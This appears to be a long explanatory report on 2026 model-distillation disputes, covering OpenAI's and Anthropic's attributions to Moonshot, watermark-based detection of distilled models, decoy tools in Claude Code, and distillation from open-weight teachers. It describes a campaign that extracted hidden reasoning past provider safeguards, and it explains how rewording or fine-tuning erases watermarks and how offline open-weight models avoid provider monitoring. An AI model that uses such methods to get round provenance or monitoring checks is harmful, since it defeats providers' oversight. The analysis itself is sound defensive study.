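Ten weeks after Brockman said it was too early to tell, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of taking part in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity the company observed to the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had identified a wider group of over 15,000 users.

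At the peak, each user sent about two requests a day, a third of the rate at which Moonshot relayed requests to Claude. No workable limit on individual accounts would have stopped this. OpenAI grouped the requests by a shared "relevant extraction pattern", so it evidently relied at least partly on their content.

The content of the requests is also good evidence of their purpose, because ordinary users have little need for hidden reasoning. Curiosity or a wish to test OpenAI's security is unlikely to explain why thousands of users made the same kind of request in two days. Those motives might explain some requests, and outside researchers did report a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August.

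Linking those users to Moonshot is harder. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and it tied only a "core cluster" to people working on Moonshot's behalf. The published totals cover all the activity, so they can't be read as Moonshot's totals. If a quarter of the users at the peak belonged to the core cluster and sent as many requests each as the others, they would have sent about 4,000 requests. That is far fewer than the 23 million exchanges in Anthropic's report, but if every request succeeded, it would yield about as many reasoning examples as DeepSeek used to start training R1.

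OpenAI did not publish the basis for its attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". In February, Anthropic had at least cited metadata matching the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI may have equally good evidence, or it may have only an IP address that Moonshot shares with other customers of a proxy service.

OpenAI's wording was also more careful in other ways than reports of it suggested. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, while *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models.

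The campaign peaked eight days after K3's launch, so the launched version can't have been trained on answers from the peak. OpenAI described the earlier activity as low-level. Any reasoning Moonshot obtained in late July more likely went into a later Kimi model, though OpenAI has published nothing that connects it to any model. When Brockman gave his interview, the campaign had been under way for about three weeks, and OpenAI had either not noticed it yet or not traced it to anyone.

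Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply. In a related accusation earlier that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI had named Moonshot among six Chinese companies in their advisory of 8 September. The agencies called distillation a "critical core" of those companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique. The claim that distillation is neutral doesn't settle whether Moonshot used false accounts to do it.

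### How independent the accusers are

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people connected with Moonshot had access to their models. Both also describe requests for the models' hidden reasoning, which suggest an effort to collect it. The 90-question comparison by Panfilov's team gives some support to the claim that Moonshot used such material in K3.

Attributions from two companies with separate logs are much more convincing than an attribution from one, provided the companies reached their conclusions independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator initially sees a 50% chance that Moonshot harvested American models' outputs, and thinks a provider is nine times as likely to name Moonshot if it did as if it did not. One attribution raises the probability to 90%, and a second, independent one raises it to almost 99%. But if OpenAI identified Moonshot from network addresses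 that Anthropic had supplied, the probability stays near 90%. AI companies do exchange such information. OpenAI said it had shared details of this campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other companies. Neither has said whether the other's data contributed to its attribution.

Kratsios's charge may be based on information from Anthropic. On 30 June, three weeks before he made it, Anthropic promised to give the US government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, and it listed Kratsios's office among those it had been working with. His remark about switching between methods of access also resembles Anthropic's February description of Moonshot's accounts as "spanning multiple access pathways". The government could have its own evidence of the internal platform, but until it says so, treating Kratsios and Anthropic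 as independent sources risks counting the same evidence twice.

Panfilov's team tested the models directly and did not need either company's logs, so its comparison is the most independent of the three. It is also the only one that concerns K3 itself, though the team would not call it proof.

There are only opinions about how much distillation helped K3. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and had attacked K3 for other reasons, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model "somewhat distilled" and about six months behind the best closed models, with its later training closer to the frontier than its pretraining. Training on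 a stronger model's answers would probably produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of computing power for pretraining combined with skill at the later stages.

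## Watermarks and planted outputs as proof of training

Resemblances like the one between K3's reasoning and Claude's are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often they arise by chance. A provider can avoid this problem by marking its answers before anyone collects them. It can hide a statistical bias in the text (a watermark) or serve a distinctive response (a planted output), and later look for the mark in the output of a rival's model. Because the provider chose the mark, it can work out how often a model that wasn't trained on its answers would show it.

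### How a green-list watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random. A green-list watermark changes the odds just before the pick:

1. Software combines the last few tokens, say the last two, with a secret key.
2. The result determines a random selection of the vocabulary, for example a quarter of it. This is the green list. The same two tokens and the same key always produce the same list.
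3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model makes its pick.
4. The last two tokens are now different, so the next pick has a new green list.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, and only "grey" is green. A strong watermark might multiply the odds of green words by 20, so the model would pick "grey" about 95% of the time. "Overcast" may be the green word after different text, so a reader wouldn't notice a consistent preference for either. The watermark has little effect where only one word fits. If that word had a probability of 99.9% and wasn't green, the model would still pick it 98% of the time.

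Anyone with the key can rebuild the green list for each token in a text and count how many tokens are on their lists. About a quarter are in ordinary text, and a much larger share are in watermarked text.

### What a student inherits

A student that trains on watermarked answers learns the teacher's word choices, including those the key influenced. After the same preceding words, it is slightly more likely to produce the same green words, even though its developer never had the key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the key's holder can detect this tendency. They called it radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images.

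To test a suspect, the provider has it write a large amount of text and counts the green tokens:

z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Here N is the number of scored tokens, S is the number of those on the green list, and γ is the fraction expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and the suspect model writes 10,000 tokens, of which 2,650 are green. Chance alone would produce about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 43. No reader could notice the difference between 25% and 26.5%, but the surplus of 150 tokens gives a z of about 3.5. An innocent model would score that high only about 3 times in 10,000, a figure called the p-value. The chance that this suspect is innocent also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test.

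### How the test can go wrong

The formula treats every token as an independent trial, but under a given key, a word that follows the same preceding words is either always green or never green. Suppose a model that was not trained on watermarked text uses one stock phrase 200 times in its 10,000 tokens, and the last word of the phrase happens to be green. The other 9,800 tokens include the expected 2,450 green ones, so the total is still 2,650 and z is again 3.5.

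To avoid false positives, investigators have to count each combination of words only once and exclude wording that the suspect model could have copied from a watermarked prompt. Sander and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on watermarked text, using only the text the models produced. When they counted each combination once but didn't exclude wording from the prompts, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, which would look like overwhelming proof of such training. With both corrections, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give for these models.

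According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), an innocent model that writes much like the teacher may choose green words more often than chance purely because of how the investigator selected the passages to score.

Testing many suspects requires a stricter threshold. If a provider tests 200 innocent models on five subjects each, it runs 1,000 tests and has about a 23% chance that at least one reaches a z of 3.5. To keep the risk of any false accusation near 1%, the provider should require a p-value of 1 in 100,000 from each test. With 10,000 tokens, that takes about 2,685 green ones, so 2,650 would no longer be enough.

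Trying many keys on one suspect has the same effect. A provider could address the suspicion that it did this by depositing its key with a third party before the suspect releases its model.

### The 2024 experiments

Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama 1 7B, on six mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the data was watermarked. The table shows the smallest watermarked share they could detect, depending on what the investigator had access to.

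| The investigator has | Suspect's parameters available | Only the suspect's text available |
|---|---|---|
| The answers the suspect trained on | 1% watermarked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% watermarked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Other watermarked text from the same teacher | 5% watermarked: p below 10⁻⁵ | 10% watermarked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

An investigator who has the student's parameters can feed it watermarked text and record which token it predicts at each point. Otherwise, the investigator has to collect text the student generates, which took roughly 10,000 queries. Running the ordinary watermark detector on that text worked poorly because the student's inherited preference for the watermark's tokens is so faint.

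The top row matters for distillation disputes because a provider that has identified an account cluster may still have the answers it sent. Those records can be mostly irrelevant and still help. In one experiment, watermarked answers made up 5% of the student's training data. When only 1% of the text the investigator tested with had actually gone into the student, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶·⁵. When 5% had, it was 10⁻¹⁶. A provider that knows a laboratory used some proxy network, but can't tell its requests from the other customers', could therefore test with everything the network received. (If the provider doesn't store the text, it has only the bottom row.)

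The watermark's design also affected the result. A green list that depended on one preceding token left a trace with a p-value around 10⁻⁴⁴, while one that depended on four left almost no trace. Short token sequences recur more often in training data, so the student has more chances to learn which tokens the watermark favors after them.

These were small models, and all the fine-tuning data came from one teacher. A commercial laboratory would typically mix several sources and keep training afterwards.

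### Mixing, rewording and further training

Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since tested harder conditions in *TextSeal*. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematical reasoning that a larger DeepSeek model had written under three watermarks. All three passed to the student, and the strongest result had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The team had the most favourable access possible for detection, since they held both the student's parameters and the reasoning it had trained on.

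*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case in which the investigator sees only the suspect's text. The method compares the suspect's answers with answers that the teacher generates under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys that were never used to serve customers. It calculates how training on each set of answers would change a small reference model, then removes the changes that ordinary text on the same subject would cause. If the suspect learned from the teacher, the remaining changes from its answers should match those from the real key better than those from the decoys. If it did not, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

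At that false-alarm rate, the method detected 79% of 1,200 distilled models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the 2024 method. When the watermark depended on three tokens, the figures were 45% and 1.3%. Most of the distilled models it missed had also failed to learn the mathematics.

The next table uses the three-token watermark and allows a looser false-alarm rate of 1%, so 1% is what guessing would achieve.

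| Condition | Distilled models detected |
|---|---|
| Trained only on watermarked answers | 99% |
| At least 75% of the answers watermarked | Over 90% |
| At most 10% watermarked | About 1% |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | 93% to 100% |
| Further fine-tuning on other data | 1% to 4% |
| Answers lightly reworded before training | 70% |
| Answers reworded more heavily | 0% |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on code | 4% |

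The absolute amount of marked text probably matters as well as its share, which may explain why the 10% row seems to contradict the 2024 result. The marked 10% was 10,000 examples in the earlier dataset and 190 in this one. The earlier watermark also depended on two tokens rather than three.

Student models trained on more heavily reworded answers scored above 77% on school mathematics, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the original answers. A laboratory that rewrites its data to improve its quality might therefore erase the watermark without knowing it was there. Further fine-tuning is also a normal part of development, so a negative result is very weak evidence that a commercial model was not distilled.

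After the student models were fine-tuned further, an investigator with a student's parameters and the exact answers it was trained on could still detect 82% to 100% of the models at the 1% rate, across all three versions of the watermark. Detection was much worse with other prompts. The students evidently retained traces of those particular answers, although their new writing no longer showed the watermark.

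The last row of the table means that an accuser has to guess what the rival was trying to learn and test that skill. Request logs help because a provider that watched a campaign already knows which skills the prompts were about. A positive result limited to those skills would also be hard to blame on stray web text.

### Marks designed for distillation

An ordinary watermark is meant to identify text, and the trace it leaves in a student is a by-product. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to strengthen that trace without making the teacher worse. The method uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. It concentrates on the green words to which the stand-in already gives a high probability, rather than favouring all green words equally, because a real student will learn the likely ones more readily.

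At the same level of accuracy for the teacher, this improved the p-value on school mathematics from 0.09 to 0.01. The figure looks weak beside Meta's, but Xu and colleagues calculate it with a deliberately cautious formula:

p = exp(−2N(S/N − γ)²)

In the example of 2,650 green tokens in 10,000, this gives a p-value of about 0.011 instead of 0.0003. A p-value of 0.01 is still too weak to justify accusing a company after testing dozens of models.

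Rewording is a problem for any mark that consists of word choices. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the mark in how a model behaves in conversation, which a student model can learn even from reworded outputs. The investigator then questions the suspected model and has another language model check its replies for the behaviour. The behaviour has to be unusual enough that other developers wouldn't train it into their models for their own reasons.

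None of this helps if the teacher only grades the student's answers, because the student never sees the teacher's words. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark the scores instead. Many programming tasks have two equally valid approaches, such as breaking a problem down from the top or building up a solution from small parts. The grader secretly favours one. If an answer is good enough, the grader raises its score by a twentieth of the scale for using the favoured approach, or lowers it by the same amount for using the other. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the student drifts towards the favoured approach.

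With GPT-6 Astra as the grader, a Qwen student trained on marked grades used the favoured approaches more often than one trained on unmarked grades, by 15 to 19 percentage points on code and 9 to 12 points on mathematics. The test problems came from different datasets than the training problems. Across two settings, Li and colleagues detected all eight marked models, and none of the 40 unmarked models crossed the detection threshold. With no false accusations in 40 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

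The researchers wrote the hidden preference into the grader's instructions. A provider would have to add it to its customers' grading requests, including those from honest companies testing their own products. Those companies would get slightly skewed marks, though a shift of a twentieth of the scale can't rank a clearly bad answer above a clearly good one.

### What Claude's watermark could prove

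Claude now has a watermark, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, gives compliance with the EU's AI Act as the reason. Anthropic didn't introduce it to catch distillers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU on or after 2 August carry marks from their first day. Anthropic planned to add the watermark to older models over the following months.

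The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that does not make any word more likely overall. A model normally picks at random among plausible words, and SynthID replaces the source of that randomness with one that depends on a key and the preceding words. Anthropic found no measurable loss for readers or customers. The trace passes to student models trained on SynthID-marked text, and Chang and colleagues detected 96% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, with a window of three tokens.

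Those students learned mathematical reasoning, but the campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark, because a program often needs one exact token. Comments and explanations carry more. A model trained only on finished programs might inherit very little of the watermark.

The watermark also does not identify who received the text. A positive test would show that a model had learned from Claude, but the answers could have come from false accounts, a transcript vendor or the web. A provider could narrow down the source by using a separate key for a cluster of suspicious accounts. If that key's trace appeared in a rival's model, the model must have learned from answers sent to those accounts, whoever passed them on. Anthropic has not said that it does this.

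Outsiders can't check this evidence. In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", but in November Stellman reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that most people still had no way to test for the mark. A service that judges single passages might not help much with distillation, because ordinary detection worked poorly on student models. A neutral auditor would need the key, or at least a large supply of text that the provider had generated with the real key and with decoy keys.

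### Llama3-V and the ancient characters

The clearest public proof that one model came from another didn't involve a watermark. In 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. Users soon noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest, with some variables renamed. Its vocabulary also had the same special symbols.

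The decisive evidence against Llama3-V came from unpublished data. ModelBest's researchers had spent months scanning ancient Chinese characters from the Warring States period and labelling them by hand. TechNode (2024) reported that Llama3-V could read these characters and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Two of Llama3-V's developers admitted that its architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's and apologised, according to the South China Morning Post.

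The shared mistakes are better evidence than the shared skill. Two good readers will agree on a character because both are right, but there are many ways to be wrong. If each of ten misread characters could plausibly be mistaken for any of five others, two independent models would make the same ten mistakes about once in 10 million cases. (The true odds would be less extreme, because some characters invite a particular mistake.)

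Llama3-V was a case of copied parameters. In tests described on besthub.dev, MiniCPM's parameters with a little random noise added behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. A distilled student learns only from the answers it receives, so it would show such a skill only if somebody had asked the teacher about those characters. ModelBest hadn't planted a mark, but its private data happened to work as one.

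A provider can create the same situation deliberately, without planting false content or giving customers worse answers. Suppose it picks 20 questions that each have two equally good answers, tosses a coin for each, and always gives the winning answer to one cluster of accounts. A model that wasn't trained on those accounts' answers would match all 20 choices about once in a million cases, and at least 18 of them about once in 5,000. These figures assume that such models have no shared preference between the answers. Because the provider chose by coin toss, a shared preference is as likely to make a match less likely as more likely. A student model may not learn 20 particular choices from a dataset of millions of answers, so the provider would probably need to repeat each choice in many different requests.

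### Decoys in Claude Code

Anthropic had at least built something of this kind by March 2026, when it accidentally published Claude Code's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

The blogger alex000kim (2026) read the code and found a setting named ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When the setting is on, Claude Code sends Anthropic's servers a request to insert definitions of fake tools. A tool is a function that a model can call, for instance to open a file. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train a rival coding model might collect references to tools that don't exist. The security company Trend Micro also described the feature as protection against competitors who train on this traffic.

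The leak is good evidence that Anthropic built the feature, but it doesn't show that Anthropic used it against anyone. In a code excerpt published by LocoreMind, the feature is off by default, and Anthropic can turn it on remotely. The servers generate the decoys, so the leaked code doesn't contain any.

Fake tools could make the stolen data less useful, or identify the thief if a rival's model later tried to call a tool Anthropic had invented. The setting's name fits both purposes. A month before the leak, Anthropic had said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less effective for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

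### Altered answers and who receives them

An advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 suggests that providers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that every customer whom the provider wrongly suspects will get worse answers and have no way to know.

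The harm from altering answers depends on how precisely the provider can target the requests it suspects. In the invented proxy network described earlier, 20,000 accounts send 5 million requests a day, and 100,000 of those requests come from a laboratory. If the provider altered one answer in every hundred across the network, it would spoil 1,000 answers for the laboratory and 49,000 for everyone else. Some of those 49,000 answers might be faulty code that programmers put into products used by people who have never dealt with the provider.

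A wrongly banned customer at least knows something has happened and can appeal, but someone who gets a subtly wrong answer will probably blame the model or their own prompt, or never find the error. Warning legitimate researchers doesn't solve this, because the people at risk are those the provider failed to recognise as legitimate.

Relaying makes the problem worse. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, an altered answer would have gone to people who thought they were using Kimi. Wrong answers can also end up on the web or in a vendor's transcripts and spread to models whose developers did no distillation.

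Altered answers may be justified in a few cases, such as when a provider is nearly certain that a cluster serves only one laboratory. But they do harm by making answers worse, which isn't necessary for proof. Using a separate watermark key or choosing at random between good answers would give the provider better evidence and leave a wrongly suspected customer no worse off.

### No public accusation has cited a mark

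None of the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba or the other companies in these disputes has publicly relied on a watermark or a planted output. Anthropic based its February 2026 attributions on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and reports from partners. OpenAI mentioned phrase patterns in R1 but did not claim to have planted them. Xu and colleagues observed in 2026 that companies making such accusations lacked statistically grounded methods to support them.

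Timing explains part of this. The campaigns Anthropic has described took place no later than July 2026, before it began watermarking Claude's text. Models released by then, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.7, could not have inherited the watermark. Only rival models trained on answers collected since August might carry it. Google put SynthID in Gemini earlier, and the US agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling Gemini. If the answers DeepSeek collected were watermarked, Google may already be able to run the test.

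A planted output is useful only while the other side doesn't know about it, so a provider that found one in a rival's model would have a reason to describe its evidence vaguely. Anthropic has not explained its claim that Claude's answers helped train three versions of Qwen. The claim could rest on evidence of this kind, though nothing Anthropic has published suggests so.

Anthropic may not always need a watermark. Sander and colleagues found that tests for memorised text can give p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰ without one, if the investigator has both the suspect model's parameters and the exact answers it may have trained on. Anthropic should have many of the answers it sent to Alibaba's accounts, and anyone can download the Qwen models whose parameters are public. Their 2024 result came from a small model that went through its data three times, and Xu and colleagues note that most such tests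 do little better than chance on the vast datasets used in pretraining. But distilled answers usually enter near the end of training, when a model is more likely to memorise them. Anthropic could run the test on Qwen and publish the result without revealing anything about how it identifies accounts.

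## Open-weight teachers that no provider can watch

Anthropic can check Qwen against its own logs only because Alibaba's requests reached Anthropic's servers. A lab that downloads a teacher model's parameters and runs the model on its own machines sends nothing to the teacher's developer.

The laboratory could instead run the same 10,000 coding tasks on its own copy of Kimi K3, a 1.56 TB set of files according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It would download the files and load them into a program that answers requests in the same format as a commercial API. The sample commands on Moonshot AI's download page send requests to "localhost", which means the computer itself, so the laboratory could disconnect its machines from the internet before sending the first task. Because Moonshot wouldn't be providing the service, it would have no account to close, no payment or network address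 to trace, no prompts to search, and no way to refuse requests.

The website that hosts the model files can record each download, but a popular model has too many downloads for the record to single anyone out. Alibaba counts over 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models and more than 300,000 models derived from them, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). A developer can also stay out of the website's records by getting the files on a disk from someone else who downloaded them.

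The laboratory gets more from each answer than a paying customer of a closed model does. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that these two open-weight models provide their full reasoning, so no one needs a workaround to extract it. The laboratory can also record the teacher's probability for every possible token. It controls how the teacher picks each token, so it can leave out any watermark that the developer's own service would add at that step.

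Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company leaves a record in the host's logs, but the host has little reason to look for distillation if the model's licence allows it.

### What the licences allow

Most current open-weight licences allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" OpenAI forbids customers to train competing models on the outputs of its hosted models, but it publishes gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In its usage policy for gpt-oss, OpenAI asks only that users "comply with all applicable law".

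Qwen releases its models under several licences. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, is under Apache 2.0. The largest Qwen3.8 model has a custom licence, under which a company that sells access to models or an "AI work assistant" needs separate permission once its revenue passes $50 million in 12 months. A licence from 2024 lets people train on outputs, but Qwen requires anyone who distributes the resulting model to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen".

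Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibit training other models on those models' outputs, while the licences for Llama 3.1 and later allow it with attribution. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires anyone who trains a model on Llama 4's outputs and distributes it to begin the model's name with "Llama".

The Kimi K3 licence does not ban training on the model's outputs. Large companies that sell access to the model need an agreement with Moonshot, and products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". But Moonshot's terms for its online service forbid using it to develop competing models. The same K3 answer can therefore be permitted or forbidden as training data, depending on whether it came from Moonshot's service or from a copy of the model running elsewhere.

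These conditions mostly apply to companies that sell or publish something. Moonshot exempts internal use from its commercial conditions, provided that nobody outside gets "the Software, its outputs, or its underlying capabilities". Qwen's custom licence has a similar exemption. A government that trained a model on K3's answers and kept it secret would therefore comply more easily than a startup that sold one. It would also not need the false accounts and resellers that exposed the distillers of Claude.

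### DeepSeek's own students

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained on R1's data. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Nobody had to detect the distillation, because DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* and gave the models names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

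DeepSeek also ran a comparison missing from the commercial disputes. It trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and another copy on the examples.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
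| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

So distillation can have a large effect, at least when the teacher is far stronger than the student. The result is weaker evidence about a company like Moonshot, whose own models are already close to the teacher's level. DeepSeek might also have narrowed the difference with a better reinforcement learning method for a model of that size.

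At R1's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, an outsider could have bought 4.3 billion tokens from DeepSeek's API for about $9,400. The real bill would have been higher, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek would have seen more than 800,000 exchanges, over five times the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. An outsider who ran the downloaded model would have produced the same data without DeepSeek seeing any of the exchanges.

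Hugging Face ran R1 on its own computing cluster and published OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset of about 220,000 math problems with R1's solutions. A laboratory can train on a dataset like this without running the teacher model itself.

### Meta's reported use of Qwen

The public learned about Meta's use of rival models from insiders. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (December 2025) described a new model, code-named Avocado, that Meta might keep closed. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Meta's team was training it using Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

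"Using" could mean that Meta trained Avocado on Qwen's answers, had Qwen grade Avocado's attempts, or had it filter data. DIGITIMES's *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development* noted that it was also unclear which Qwen model Meta had used. The article listed OpenAI's "proprietary systems" among the sources, whereas The Decoder named gpt-oss. This discrepancy is serious because training a competing model on OpenAI's proprietary models would break its terms, while gpt-oss is free to use. The Decoder's version is more specific and fits better with the other two models, both of which are open-weight.

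If the report is right, it is decent evidence that Meta used Qwen to train Avocado, but not that Qwen affected the resulting model. Alibaba could not have confirmed the use from its own records. No one reported finding traces of Qwen in Avocado, which Meta had not yet released.

### The name left in Composer 2

On 19 March 2026, Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2. Cursor described how it trained the model but did not mention that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within a day, a developer debugging requests to Cursor's API noticed the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. The first part of the identifier is the base model's name, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning.

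Users then pressed Cursor to explain, and one asked in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* why it hadn't displayed Kimi's name, which the licence required large products to do. Cursor confirmed the base model but said that it accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison reproduced, and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised partnership. Cursor later published a paper on its method, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

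Cursor built on Kimi's parameters, which is different from training on Kimi's answers and generally easier to prove. Further training starts from the base model's parameters, so the new model usually keeps the same architecture and vocabulary, and many of its parameters stay close to their original values. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their parameters won't match this closely. An investigator who has both sets of parameters can compare them. A student that learns only from a teacher's answers keeps its own architecture, vocabulary and starting parameters.

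DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on examples generated by R1. Anyone can establish that it started from Qwen by comparing the two models' parameters. The same comparison with R1 would not reveal R1's role, even though the model learned much of its mathematics from R1's examples.

Outsiders had no parameters to compare because Cursor sells only access to Composer 2. They relied on a label that Cursor could have changed in minutes. If Cursor had changed it, they could only have tested the model's answers. Those tests would have been harder because Cursor used about three times as much computing power for further training as Moonshot had used to train the base model.

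### How much worse the unwatched teachers are

A distiller who wants to hide from Anthropic or OpenAI has to settle for a weaker teacher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In September, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

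The most recent estimate across many skills dates from May, when Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on its capability index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, so the overall gap may have changed.

Government evaluators broadly agree that GLM-5.2 trails the leading models in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that it was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

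Benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. A distiller would notice the difference, because a teacher that fails on unfamiliar tasks produces bad training examples for those tasks.

Still, a half-year lag is a small drawback for a government that values secrecy. A teacher at that level can already do a lot of harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped to users. The distiller also gets unlimited answers, full reasoning and token probabilities, which make up for some of the teacher's weakness. The lag would matter much more to a state trying to match the newest closed models, since an open-weight teacher can't demonstrate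 skills it doesn't have.

Distillation that providers did see may also have narrowed the gap. Anthropic says Zhipu trained its GLM models on Claude's hidden reasoning. If so, a laboratory that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines gets some of Claude's ability indirectly. Anthropic might notice Zhipu's requests, but it would never receive one from that laboratory. If providers stopped the first distiller, training on its open-weight models would therefore be less attractive to others.

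### What could still give it away

Investigators can download an open-weight teacher, which they can't do with Claude, and generate as much text as they need to compare its style or token probabilities with the student's. But even a good match wouldn't show that the student's developer ran the teacher, since the student might have learned from a public dataset of the teacher's outputs or from one of Qwen's 300,000 derivatives. The comparison also requires querying the student, which investigators can't do if it stays inside a government building.

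Electricity and hardware are poor clues, because distillation needs so little of either. Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 10 kilowatts and produces 5,000 tokens a second from R1 (both numbers are assumptions). It would write 4.3 billion tokens in about ten days and use 2,400 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in three months. Training the student is cheap as well. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

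6 × 32 billion parameters × 4.3 billion tokens ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

That covers one pass through the data and is about one seven-thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2.5. A programme a hundred times larger would need a hundred such servers for the same ten days, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary data centre. Smaller teachers need even less hardware. Alibaba says a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B can run on a laptop.

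A state that first wants to train its own large base model needs a big cluster, which satellites or power records might reveal. But they would show only that somebody was doing a lot of computing. The cluster would look the same from outside if its owner spent a few days training on R1's answers.

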